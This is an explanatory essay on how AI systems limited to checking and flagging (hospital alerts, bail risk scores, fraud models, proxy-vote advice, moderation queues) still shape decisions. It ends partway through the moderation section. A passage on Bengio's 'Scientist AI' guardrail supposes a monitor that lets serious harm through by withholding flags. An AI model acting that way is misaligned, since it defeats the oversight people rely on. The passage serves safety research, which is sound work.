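# Hidden decision power of AI systems confined to checking and flagging

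## What it means for a checking system to hold decision power

Many AI systems check cases and flag some of them for attention, while a person, or sometimes another system, makes the decision. Hospitals, courts, banks and online platforms all use AI this way, usually because they want a machine's speed and consistency without giving it the authority to decide. The system may still influence outcomes through which cases it flags, which it leaves unflagged and how it words the flags.

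Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, includes in it a score that predicts whether a patient is about to get worse. The 2021 study protocol *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes how the score is used in one hospital. Every 15 minutes, a statistical model converts each patient's latest readings on 31 physiological measures into a number between 0 and 100, and the clinical team gets an alert if that number is above a chosen level. The model cannot move anyone to intensive care, but an alert can easily determine which patient the physicians see next, because each team there has 12 patients on average and as many as 20, spread over several units.

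Such a model is a checking system, meaning an AI system that may mark cases or comment on them but may not issue the final decision. The decider is the person, body or other system with the formal right to settle the case, here the physician. A flag is any mark, score, label or comment that the checking system uses to single out a case, and the threshold is the score above which it does so. The system produces a false positive when it flags a case that did not deserve a flag, and a false negative when it fails to flag one that did.

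Lowering the alert threshold leaves fewer deteriorating patients unnoticed but sends the ward more false alarms. How good this tradeoff can be depends on the model. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 comparison of six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, found no threshold at which Epic's index struck a favorable balance. NEWS, a score simple enough to calculate by hand, did better. At the high-risk threshold, it gave a median warning of eight hours, compared with one hour for Epic's index. Hundreds of hospitals nonetheless use Epic's index, as Gallo and colleagues noted in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). There was little rigorous evidence at the time on how such alerts affect patients. A systematic review had found one trial that randomized individual patients, and that trial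 showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

### Where the system sits, and what its flag sets off

A checking system can sort cases before anyone looks at them. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from New Zealand employment law, which allows 90 days to raise most grievances. A worker calls a law firm 80 days after losing a job. The firm's AI intake assistant applies the firm's criteria and marks the caller as "not a fit". The lawyers have the formal right to take the case, but they never learn of it, and the deadline passes ten days later. Political theorists call this kind of influence agenda-setting.

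Sorting can also be less visible than a rejection. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, describes plans to have AI label responses to public consultations by theme. Officials would still choose the policy, but their picture of public opinion would depend on the labels, and a different set of defensible labels could give them a different picture.

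In other cases, the system prompts a reviewer during the work. The ward alert does this, and so does a risk score shown to a judge who will hear the case regardless. The decider then weighs the flag against whatever other information they can see.

A system may also check a decision that someone has already reached. It can still influence that decision, because people who know a check is coming can adjust beforehand. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points to work by Almog and colleagues on AI review of human decisions, in which mistakes have worse consequences for the decision-maker once the AI can publicly overrule them. A system that can overrule is more than a checking system, but a flag that a supervisor reads could have a milder version of the same effect, even on decisions that are never flagged.

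A checking system's decision power depends as much on what happens when it raises a flag as on where it sits in the process. Suppose a fraud model flags a bank transfer. One bank might send an analyst a note while the money moves, while another might hold the transfer until an analyst releases it. The analyst has the final say at both banks, but if the analyst does nothing, the payment goes through at the first and stays frozen at the second. Releasing the payment later also can't undo the loss to a customer who needed the money that afternoon. A system whose flags trigger provisional action therefore has some decision power immediately, and it may determine the whole outcome if the person responsible for the final decision is busy.

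### Formal authority and effective power

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the gap between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is the actual ability to change the decision.

In their model a superior must choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them. She studies them herself and learns their payoffs with probability E. Her subordinate learns them with probability e and then proposes the one he likes best. If she has done her own study, she picks her favorite, and his proposal carries no weight. If she has not, she approves his, because a blind pick could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

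E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favorite, and g(E) is what the studying costs her. The middle term covers the cases in which he has effective power and no formal authority. They make up a share (1 − E)·e of the total. If she gets to the bottom of one case in five and he of nine in ten, he controls 72 cases in every hundred.

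Approving the subordinate's proposal is the superior's best choice given what she knows, so she need not be lazy or gullible to do it. Overload and urgency increase his effective power because they leave her less time to investigate for herself. Aghion and Tirole observe that an overloaded superior ends up endorsing many projects she would not have chosen.

The model fits checking systems imperfectly, because its subordinate has private interests, such as an easier job or a better career, and a fraud score has none. The part about information still applies: someone without time to check a case will follow the person or system that has checked it. The quantity α then measures how well the flagging rule serves the decider's own aims. A vendor could still lower α by setting a high threshold to reduce complaints about false alarms.

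### The steering effect and how to estimate it

Effective power comes in degrees, so it needs a measure. The steering effect of a flag is the change in a case's outcome that the flag causes when the facts of the case stay the same:

steering effect = P(outcome | flagged, facts x) − P(outcome | not flagged, facts x)

Each term is the probability of an outcome, say a transfer to intensive care, for a case with facts x. If such a patient has a 42% chance of transfer with an alert and 30% without, the steering effect is 12 percentage points. If the physicians would have done the same either way, the effect is zero. The measure has to use probabilities because a single case shows little. As benjosaur remarks, two people working without AI would often reach different conclusions, so one should look for a shift in the distribution of outcomes.

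Comparing all flagged patients with all unflagged ones would give the wrong answer, since flagged patients are sicker. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only cases close to the threshold. Suppose alerts go out at a score of 65. Patients who score 64 or 65 are about equally ill on average, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have put many of them on the other side of the threshold, but only those who score 65 set off an alert. Any sudden jump in the transfer rate at 65 is therefore caused by the alert. The estimate holds for borderline cases and may not hold for a patient who scores 95, whom the staff would probably have noticed anyway.

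The method also requires that nothing else change at the threshold, but something often does. Albright faced this problem in Kentucky, where judges setting bail already had an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, without changing how the scores were calculated. Other things also differed at the line between moderate and high risk, but they had differed there before June 2011 too, so Albright compared the jump in lenient bail decisions at that line before and after the change. The new policy also told judges to consider the predictions, which by Albright's estimate they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% among borderline cases.

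*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that most predictive models only inform decisions, and that a "fuzzy" form of regression discontinuity exists for such tools. The plain form is often enough to measure the steering effect on decisions, because the flag switches on cleanly at the threshold and the decision is the outcome of interest. The fuzzy form tests whether the extra treatment helped, by dividing the jump in patients' health at the threshold by the jump in the share of patients who received the treatment.

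Scores that update all day are harder to study because an early alert can change later scores. Gallo and colleagues summarized each hospital stay by its highest score. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, worked out what such a comparison measures when alerts have this effect. Suppose a patient just crosses the alert threshold in the morning and would have climbed far above it by evening without treatment. The alert prompts treatment that lowers the evening score, so the morning score remains the highest. The patient is then compared with people just below the threshold who were never going to climb, and the two groups are not equally ill. In one of Hait's examples, where alerts lower later scores for half the patients and raise them for the rest, an alert that cuts risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. Comparing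 only patients closer to the threshold does not remove this bias, but a fuzzy design based on each patient's first score does, provided that early and late treatment work equally well. Hait did not reanalyze the hospital data, so the result is a warning about the method and does not show whether that alert worked.

The size of the effect also depends on how a checking system is set up. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who respond less to an algorithm the more often it recommends detention. A lower threshold produced more of these recommendations and a larger measured effect of the algorithm on decisions, but the correctness of the decisions barely changed. The judges' psychology was assumed, but the simulation shows why an estimate from one threshold may not apply to another.

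### The argument in four premises

The case that checking systems hold decision power runs as follows.

1. A flag changes the chance that the decider examines a case.
2. When the decider does examine a case, the flag changes the verdict.
3. A case without a flag gets less scrutiny than it would have received with no checking system in place.
4. Accuracy alone does not settle what to flag or how to word the flag.

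It follows that whoever or whatever makes those choices partly determines outcomes.

The first three premises are empirical, and each can fail in a particular workplace. The first and third are easy to confuse. An alert might bring a doctor to one bedside sooner while the ordinary rounds go on as before. It would then change who gets examined without making the unflagged patients worse off. They lose out when staff have limited attention and the flagged cases take it up, or when staff treat the absence of a flag as a sign that all is well. Sorting systems are the clearest example, because a manager who approves an AI-made shortlist sees only the names on it. Strydom therefore advises law firms to focus their audits on rejected inquiries, because an accepted inquiry still reaches a lawyer who can catch a mistake.

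Kentucky is good evidence that a flag can change a decision, since the judges had to rule on every one of those defendants with or without a recommendation. Albright looked separately at people facing misdemeanor charges with no risk factors, for whom a low score gave the judge no new information. Even in this group, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant goes on to commit a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. However, several studies that Albright cites find that decision-makers frequently overrule algorithms. Overruling limits the effect of recommendations but does not eliminate it, since a judge who rejects most of them may still release more people than the same judge would have released without them.

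The fourth premise is different in kind, and arithmetic comes close to proving it. Suppose a model gives the exactly correct probability p that a patient will deteriorate. An alert is worth sending when the expected harm of staying silent, p times the harm of a miss (M), exceeds the expected harm of alerting, (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm (F). The threshold is therefore p = F / (F + M). A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should set its threshold at 10%, while one that considers them equally bad should set it at 50%. Even if both used the same flawless model, patients with probabilities between 10% and 50% would trigger alerts only in the first hospital.

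Designers also choose what the model predicts. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a designer turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The same prediction can also reach the decider as a bare number, a label such as "high risk", or advice to act. Kentucky changed only how the prediction reached judges, and their decisions changed.

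The conclusion uses the phrase "whoever or whatever" because the source of these choices varies. A hospital committee may set the threshold, or the vendor's default may stand because nobody revisited it. When a language model writes a free-text comment on a case, possibly no person chose the wording. The conclusion also includes "partly" because these choices don't affect every patient. Choosing between a 10% and a 50% threshold makes no difference to a patient at 3% or 90%, or to anyone whose doctor ignores the alerts.

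### The thermometer objection

This argument may seem too broad, because it would also give a thermometer decision power. A nurse who reads 39.5°C calls a doctor, which she might not have done without the reading, yet nobody would say that the thermometer has power over the ward.

The objection is right that a checking system doesn't want anything or deserve blame for what follows, but the four premises don't claim otherwise. They concern choices that the facts leave open. A thermometer reading involves almost no such choice, because only one reading is correct for a given temperature and every sound thermometer will show it. But if the manufacturer adds a red light that comes on at 38°C, it has made a choice, since a threshold of 37.5 or 38.5 would have been just as faithful to the temperature. That choice gives the manufacturer a small influence over which patients the doctor hears about.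 In Kentucky, the risk scores were like the thermometer reading, and the recommendation was like the red light.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want an AI that has exactly one valid probability to give for each question, because a choice among equally correct answers would give it "degrees of freedom" to influence the world. An AI that only makes predictions can still have such a choice, because some forecasts help to bring about what they predict, as a published election forecast may. Several different forecasts could then each come true if announced.

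How closely a checking system resembles a thermometer depends on how much the facts leave to its judgment. A system that reported a well-calibrated probability for every case, in the order the cases came in, with no threshold or comment, would come close. Few checking systems can work like that, since they are usually meant to spare people from looking at every case.

### Why some people favor confining AI to checking

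Most of the research that Green (2022) reviews in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as government policies require. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 20 of which restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. He says governments hope to combine the algorithm's accuracy and consistency with the official's discretion and attention to the individual. He thinks this hope is misplaced, and he warns that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools while shifting the blame to the officials who use them.

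The argument from AI safety starts from a different fear, that a very capable AI acting on its own could pursue goals nobody gave it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One use would be as a guardrail around other AI systems. When another system proposes an action, the guardrail works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if the estimate passes a threshold. In the mildest form, the guardrail only raises a warning, and a decider chooses what to do. If the rejection is automatic and nobody can lift it, the guardrail becomes the decider for every action it blocks, rather than a checking system.

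The 2025 proposal acknowledges that even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because its users act on the answers. The proposed remedies target the system's motives. Its training objective would not depend on what happens in the real world, it would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to predict events as if its answer had no effect on those events.

Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build safe and trustworthy AI, and it has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026 the group published a formal version of the safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step may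 reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers once it is in use. It then gives an upper limit, C × R, on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

The reason for expecting R to be small applies directly to checking systems. A guardrail with the goal of letting a serious harm through would do so by not flagging it. This would take many false negatives, each consistent with the others, and few predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. C should stay small because nothing in training favors the pattern. The argument has not yet been tested empirically, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

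If the argument holds, it rules out one source of hidden decision power, a checker with aims of its own. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or a choice of training data that tilts the predictions. It also leaves in place the choices in the fourth premise. The guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted harm passes a threshold, and someone has to set that threshold and define harm. When several self-fulfilling forecasts are possible, separate code chooses among them using explicit criteria that others can audit. The people who write those criteria, rather than the predictor, would then hold the power to decide which forecast is given.

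## How advisers without a vote shape decisions

People who design checking systems are in much the same position as human advisers who have no vote. Political scientists and economists have studied such advisers since the 1960s. Their models explain how someone with no right to decide can still change the outcome. Research on firms that advise shareholders gives an idea of how large the effect can be.

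### Keeping a matter from being decided

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face: people also exercise it when they keep a matter from coming up for decision at all, for instance by upholding customs and procedures that confine debate to harmless topics. They criticized colleagues who looked for power only in decisions, commonly by picking the important disputes in a city and recording whose side won. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old university policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits there in silence. He may fear that colleagues would think him disloyal, expect to lose the vote, or assume that a committee would shelve the proposal. A researcher who studied only recorded disputes would miss that the policy's supporters had won, because the minutes would show no dispute.

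Things that never happen are hard to study, and the idea of a nondecision is also ambiguous. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control over which issues come up from a general bias that keeps some issues out without anyone intervening. Suppose a tool that sorts complaints to a city government rarely flags those written in Vietnamese. The people complaining wait for an answer whatever the reason. If a manager told the vendor to leave out complaints in Vietnamese, that manager has exercised power over the people who wrote them. But the cause could also be a gap in the model's training data, which may be nobody's choice.

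Law clerks at the US Supreme Court help decide which cases it hears. The Court receives thousands of petitions a year and hears fewer than a hundred cases. Most justices pool their clerks, so one clerk reads a petition and writes a memo for all of those justices, recommending whether to take the case. Four justices must vote to take it, or the lower court's ruling stands. A memo that makes a petition sound routine can therefore lead the Court to turn it down before any justice has read it. Measuring how often votes match memos would not show how often this happens, because many petitions are so weak that the justices would have turned them down without a memo.

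### Take it or leave it

An adviser who writes the proposal has more influence over the outcome. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already fixed by law, perhaps zero or last year's figure. Romer and Rosenthal call the official an agenda setter and assume he wants the largest budget he can get.

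Suppose the superintendent needs the support of a voter who would ideally spend $5 million and who judges a budget only by its distance from that amount. If the referendum fails, the budget will be $2 million. Since $8 million is as far from her ideal as $2 million is, she will accept anything up to $8 million. The superintendent asks for $8 million and gets it. The voter would much rather have had $5 million, but nobody offered it, and she is no better off than if she had voted no.

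In general, if her ideal is m and the fallback is a lower figure s, the most she will accept is 2m − s. A fallback of $4 million would limit the superintendent to $6 million, while a fallback of zero would let him have $10 million. The worse the fallback is for her, the more he can get. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback and weakens his threat, though they admit this seems perverse. They proposed a test in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal maximum. That maximum depended on what each district had spent in 1916, so the fallback varied widely between districts for reasons outside any superintendent's control.

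A setter who can keep proposing may do better still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. She gets her favorite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds, for example, when legislators are dividing up money. Such predictions are sensitive to their assumptions. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that the original model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

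A checking system lacks most of what makes an agenda setter powerful. It cannot write the proposal, and the decider is usually free to do something other than what it suggests. An AI-made shortlist comes closest to the setter's power. Suppose a screening tool passes three applicants to a manager, who can hire one of them or leave the job vacant. The worse a vacancy would be for her, the weaker the candidate she will accept. She can get around the shortlist by reading all the applications, but the tool was bought so that she wouldn't have to.

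The people who install a checking system may also be able to choose the fallback, which the superintendent cannot do because the law sets his. A bank that installs a fraud model, for example, decides what happens to a flagged transfer that nobody reviews.

### Steering a rational decider with true information

A checking system that reports only true results can still steer a careful decider. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of the truth. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

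With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The chance of guilt in this group is 30 out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent, and so convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

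The prosecutor has told no lies and the judge has reasoned correctly, but the investigation has not made her verdicts more accurate. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, 30 guilty and 40 innocent, and she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the cases.

The prosecutor's investigation works like a flag with no false negatives and many false positives. A bank could end up with a similar flag by setting a low threshold, without wanting to steer anyone. The rules of probability limit how much a flag can influence decisions, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. If a share p of cases deserve action and the decider acts only when the chance is at least q, she will act in at most p/q of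 all cases, however the cases are flagged. In the example, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

A more demanding judge is therefore harder to steer. If she convicts only at 90%, the prosecutor can get at most 33 convictions in a hundred, barely more than he would get if she knew the truth. Robertson studied a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one, and found that the prosecutor still gains even when this aversion is extreme, as long as he does not underestimate it. In the example above, if he designs the investigation for a judge who convicts at 50% but she requires 60%, she acquits everyone.

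The prosecutor may also have to guess how many defendants are guilty. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), he knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, that record fits any rate of guilt from 20%, where half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, to 70%, where all of those convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty. The paper works out which investigations hold up best when the prosecutor knows this little. The vendor of a checking system may face the same problem if it can see how often clients act on its flags but not how many cases deserved action.

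The example depends on the judge having only two options. Evidence of guilt can lead her to convict, while evidence of innocence does not hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. If a hospital ward instead gave each patient nursing time in strict proportion to their estimated risk, the design of the flags would affect which patients received the nursing but not the average amount.

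### What proxy advisers do to shareholder votes

Shareholders of public companies mostly vote by proxy, without attending the annual meeting, and a large investment manager has to vote on thousands of proposals each year. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business of advising these managers how to vote. ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients. These proxy advisers have no vote, so they have effective power only if the investors who hold the formal authority follow their advice.

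Investors tend to vote against a proposal when ISS opposes it, but this may be because everyone can see that the proposal is bad. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko summarizes a study with Yao Shen that used a regression discontinuity to separate ISS's influence from the quality of the proposal. The study covers "say on pay" votes, which are nonbinding shareholder votes on top executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first compared a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the median of its industry peers. It examined the company's pay practices in depth only if the returns fell short. Companies just above and just below the median are similar, but only those below it received the in-depth review.

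The chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% just above the cutoff to 25% just below it. Shareholder support also dropped there, and Malenko and Shen calculate that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. A pay plan that would have passed with 95% would therefore get about 70% if ISS opposed it, and companies usually change their pay practices when dissent exceeds 20%.

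The ISS screen was a crude checking system that flagged companies for an analyst to examine further. About 15% of companies just above the cutoff avoided a negative recommendation only because no analyst looked at them as closely. The flag changed which companies ISS examined closely, and its resulting recommendations changed how shareholders voted.

Malenko and Shen checked the result in several ways. Support did not jump at the same point in samples where ISS had not used the rule, and executive pay was no different on either side of it. A standard test for whether companies had nudged their returns over the line did not undermine the comparison. Strictly, the estimate covers only borderline companies, pay votes and those two years. Ordinary correlations gave a similar figure in this sample and stayed stable across other companies and later years, which makes a wider effect plausible but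 does not prove it.

Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors*, conclude that nobody has established how much influence proxy advisers have. They collect estimates of how much support falls when the proxy adviser ISS opposes a proposal. These range from 17 percentage points for employee stock plans to 27 for pay votes, but most are correlations. They also cite a finding that ISS opposition is associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions but only a 2% difference among retail investors, meaning individuals who vote their own shares. If bad proposals explained the whole pattern, individuals would probably turn against them too. However, individuals may study proposals less or want different things from a company, so the gap is not an exact measure of ISS's influence.

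Larcker and Tayan's review includes a count of 114 institutions, managing $5 trillion, whose votes matched ISS's recommendations at least 99.5% of the time. These institutions seem to exercise little judgment of their own, though an investor who finds the advice good and cheap has reason to follow it. Malenko and Shen found that ISS had more influence at companies where more of the institutions had small stakes or traded often. Such investors gain little from doing their own research. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the same pattern, because a superior who seldom investigates leaves more of the decisions to her subordinate.

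The review also mentions a view that is especially relevant to flags. The legal scholar Douglas Sarro argues that proxy advisers influence investors mainly by directing their attention toward some proposals and away from others. If he is right, an investor might make up her own mind about every proposal she studies, but the adviser could still steer her by influencing which ones she studies.

### Slanted advice from an adviser with no stake in the outcome

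An adviser with no stake in a decision can still have a reason to lean one way. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2024) shows this using Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework. The proxy adviser in the paper doesn't care who wins the vote and only wants to sell research reports. Investors will pay more for a report when the vote looks close, because their own votes matter little otherwise. We therefore can't assume that a proxy adviser is neutral because it owns no shares in the companies it judges, or that a fraud model is neutral because it has no desires.

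When most shareholders expect a candidate for director to be good and there is no recommendation, nearly everyone votes in favor and nobody needs the adviser's report. If the adviser opposes all the bad candidates and some of the good ones, shareholders who see only the recommendation can't tell whether an opposed candidate is good or bad. Their votes split, the result becomes uncertain, and other shareholders buy the report to find out. The adviser therefore profits most by selling an accurate report while recommending against the expected winner too often. It has no need to do this if the outcome was already uncertain.

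Malenko and colleagues suggest that simple rules can produce the slant without a visible contradiction. For example, ISS generally opposes directors who sit on more than five boards. Its report can truthfully describe such a director's excellent qualifications while its recommendation, which follows the rule, stays negative. Their argument is a model of the adviser's incentives, not a finding that ISS deliberately misleads anyone. It also doesn't imply that the recommendations are harmful, since small shareholders who never read reports would otherwise mostly vote with management, and a slanted recommendation still carries some information.

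Vendors of checking systems could have a similar incentive. A customer who sees no alerts for months may doubt that the subscription is useful, so a vendor might prefer a threshold that produces regular alerts. The flags would then reflect the vendor's aims, even though the fraud score has no aims of its own.

### Changing course before the advice arrives

Companies adjust executive pay before a proxy adviser makes its recommendation. According to Larcker and Tayan, 72% of public companies review a proxy adviser's policies on pay, and a significant share of these change their pay plans in response. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter found that 53% of companies pay their chief executive less than they otherwise would to avoid a negative recommendation.

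This resembles the silence of Bachrach and Baratz's professor, because the company gives way before anyone votes. The 25-point estimate therefore leaves out part of the adviser's influence. A company that redesigns its pay plan to satisfy ISS gets a positive recommendation and a comfortable vote, so in the data it looks like a company that ISS never affected. If everyone obeyed an adviser's rules in advance, the adviser might issue no negative recommendations, and a study of its recommendations could not measure its influence.

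Whether this adaptation is good depends on the rules. Some people would welcome lower pay for chief executives, for example. But Larcker and Tayan cite two studies which found that proxy advisers have helped make pay more alike across companies, and that this uniformity was associated with worse results for shareholders. In another study, share prices reacted badly when companies changed their pay plans to fit ISS's guidelines. The evidence on the quality of the advice is mixed, though, because ISS's recommendations in contested board elections have been associated with higher returns.

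People screened by a checking system can adapt in the same way if they know what it flags. A company can read ISS's published guidelines and adjust its plan to fit. A customer whose bank keeps its fraud rules secret has to guess, and might stop making some legitimate payments after the bank freezes one.

### Regulators respond, and AI takes over some of the advice

Regulators in the United States have repeatedly changed course on proxy advisers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed stricter standards on them in 2019 and declined to enforce them two years later, as Larcker and Tayan recount. An executive order of December 11, 2025, told regulators to review their rules on these firms. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (January 2026), Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, complained that proxy advisers could influence how companies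 are run without buying any shares. He put part of the blame on the SEC itself. Managers had come to believe that they should vote on everything, and the SEC's past guidance had led them to see hired advice as a safe way to do so.

The Justice Department has since withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take action against ISS, and cited "significant competition concerns" (Law360, *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*). Investment managers were slower to change. Daly described them as still in "business-as-usual" mode, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).

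On December 2, 2026, the SEC said in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* that a manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as an index fund, can agree that the manager will not vote or will only abstain. The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that managers who do vote remain responsible for their decisions even if they use a proxy adviser, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

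Advisers have effective power because investors have more votes to cast than they can study. The guidance addresses that cause, not the recommendations themselves. One alternative it allows, "mirror voting", may preserve some of the advisers' influence. A fund that uses it follows the outcome among the other shareholders, so if they follow ISS, the fund does too, without having read the advice.

Some investors are replacing proxy advisers with software. A large financial institution announced in January 2026 that it would use AI tools instead of proxy advisers for votes at US companies, according to *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices and Adviser Reliance*. Daly welcomed the idea that same month. ESG Dive quotes him imagining an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements and recommends votes in line with a manager's stated values, at almost no cost.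 He also said that such agents would need oversight and that AI should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The advisers are moving toward AI as well. Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis is merging with the technology company Clarity AI.

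An investor who makes this switch can write the voting criteria instead of accepting ISS's, and so regains some influence. But the investor still has no more time to read proxy statements, and may approve the AI's recommendations as readily as others approved those of ISS. If many investors used the same model, they could also share its mistakes.

### How far the comparison with machines holds

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Someone working with a checking system often lacks this kind of knowledge, which can make her easier to steer than the judge. Suppose that 2% of a bank's transfers are fraudulent and that an analyst wants to block a transfer only if fraud is at least 50% likely. If she knows how reliable the flags are, no flagging rule can get her to block more than 4% of transfers. Now suppose the model flags 20% of transfers, including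 all the fraudulent ones. Only one flag in ten is right, so an analyst who knew this would not block a transfer because of a flag alone. If she wrongly believes that half of the flags are right, she blocks every flagged transfer, five times the maximum for an analyst who knows the flags' reliability. The decider therefore needs to know a checking system's error rates to be protected, even if the system is honest.

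Bachrach and Baratz's idea applies well to systems that sort cases before anyone sees them. The professor's silence left no trace in the minutes, but a checking system usually calculates a score for every case, including those it does not flag. An auditor can later examine the unflagged cases, but only if the operator keeps the records and allows access to them. Larcker and Tayan report that proxy advisers' recommendations have disappeared from the databases researchers relied on, which makes these advisers harder to study.

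The setter model applies much less often, since it requires a decider who cannot amend the proposal or look for other options. A radiologist who receives a scan with one suspicious area marked can still examine the whole scan. A recruiter who receives only a shortlist is in a weaker position, and a lawyer whose intake software turns a caller away has no chance to accept or reject the case.

The shareholder studies provide the best numbers, but they describe an unusual group of decision-makers. An institution with a small stake in thousands of companies loses little if it votes wrongly on one of them, and it can cite ISS's advice if anyone complains. A moderator with a long queue of posts is in a similar position. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has much more reason to check the advice, so a flag would probably influence her less than a negative ISS recommendation influences a pay vote.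 The Kentucky judges fall in between, since they ruled on each defendant personally but could share the blame for a bad outcome.

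## Choosing which cases get examined in content moderation

Large social media platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so checking systems select most of what human moderators see. Moderators can keep or remove any post they examine, but most posts never reach them. Meta and TikTok employ tens of thousands of reviewers and still rely on AI to filter posts first (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*).

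### How a moderation queue works

A model first estimates the probability that a post breaks the platform's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that reads the policy and the post and returns a verdict, a probability and its reasoning. The operator then sets the flagging threshold by trying values on labeled posts until the flags meet a target, such as nine in ten being correct.

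Many platforms in effect use two thresholds. If p is very high, software removes the post without human review, so the software is the decider for that post. If p is low, the post stays up unless a user reports it. Posts in the uncertain range between the two thresholds go to human reviewers, and for those posts the AI is a checking system.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how flagged posts then reach reviewers. When a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses a queue that suits their skills, such as languages, and gives them the highest-priority post in it. The reviewer can keep the post, remove it, move it to another queue or put it back. Because new posts keep arriving, a low-priority post may not be reviewed until its whole audience has seen it.

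How far down the list reviewers get depends on how many posts they can examine in a day. Explaining its statistics, Facebook (2019) gave four reasons why people see harmful content on its site. In only one of them did the company review the content and misjudge it. In the other three, it caught the content after people had seen it, took too long to review it, or never learned of it.

### The threshold rule and the values in it

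The rule for setting a hospital's alert threshold works for posts too. A platform should flag a post when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of flagging a harmless post and c_FN is the cost of missing one that breaks the rules. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put a dollar figure on a threat.

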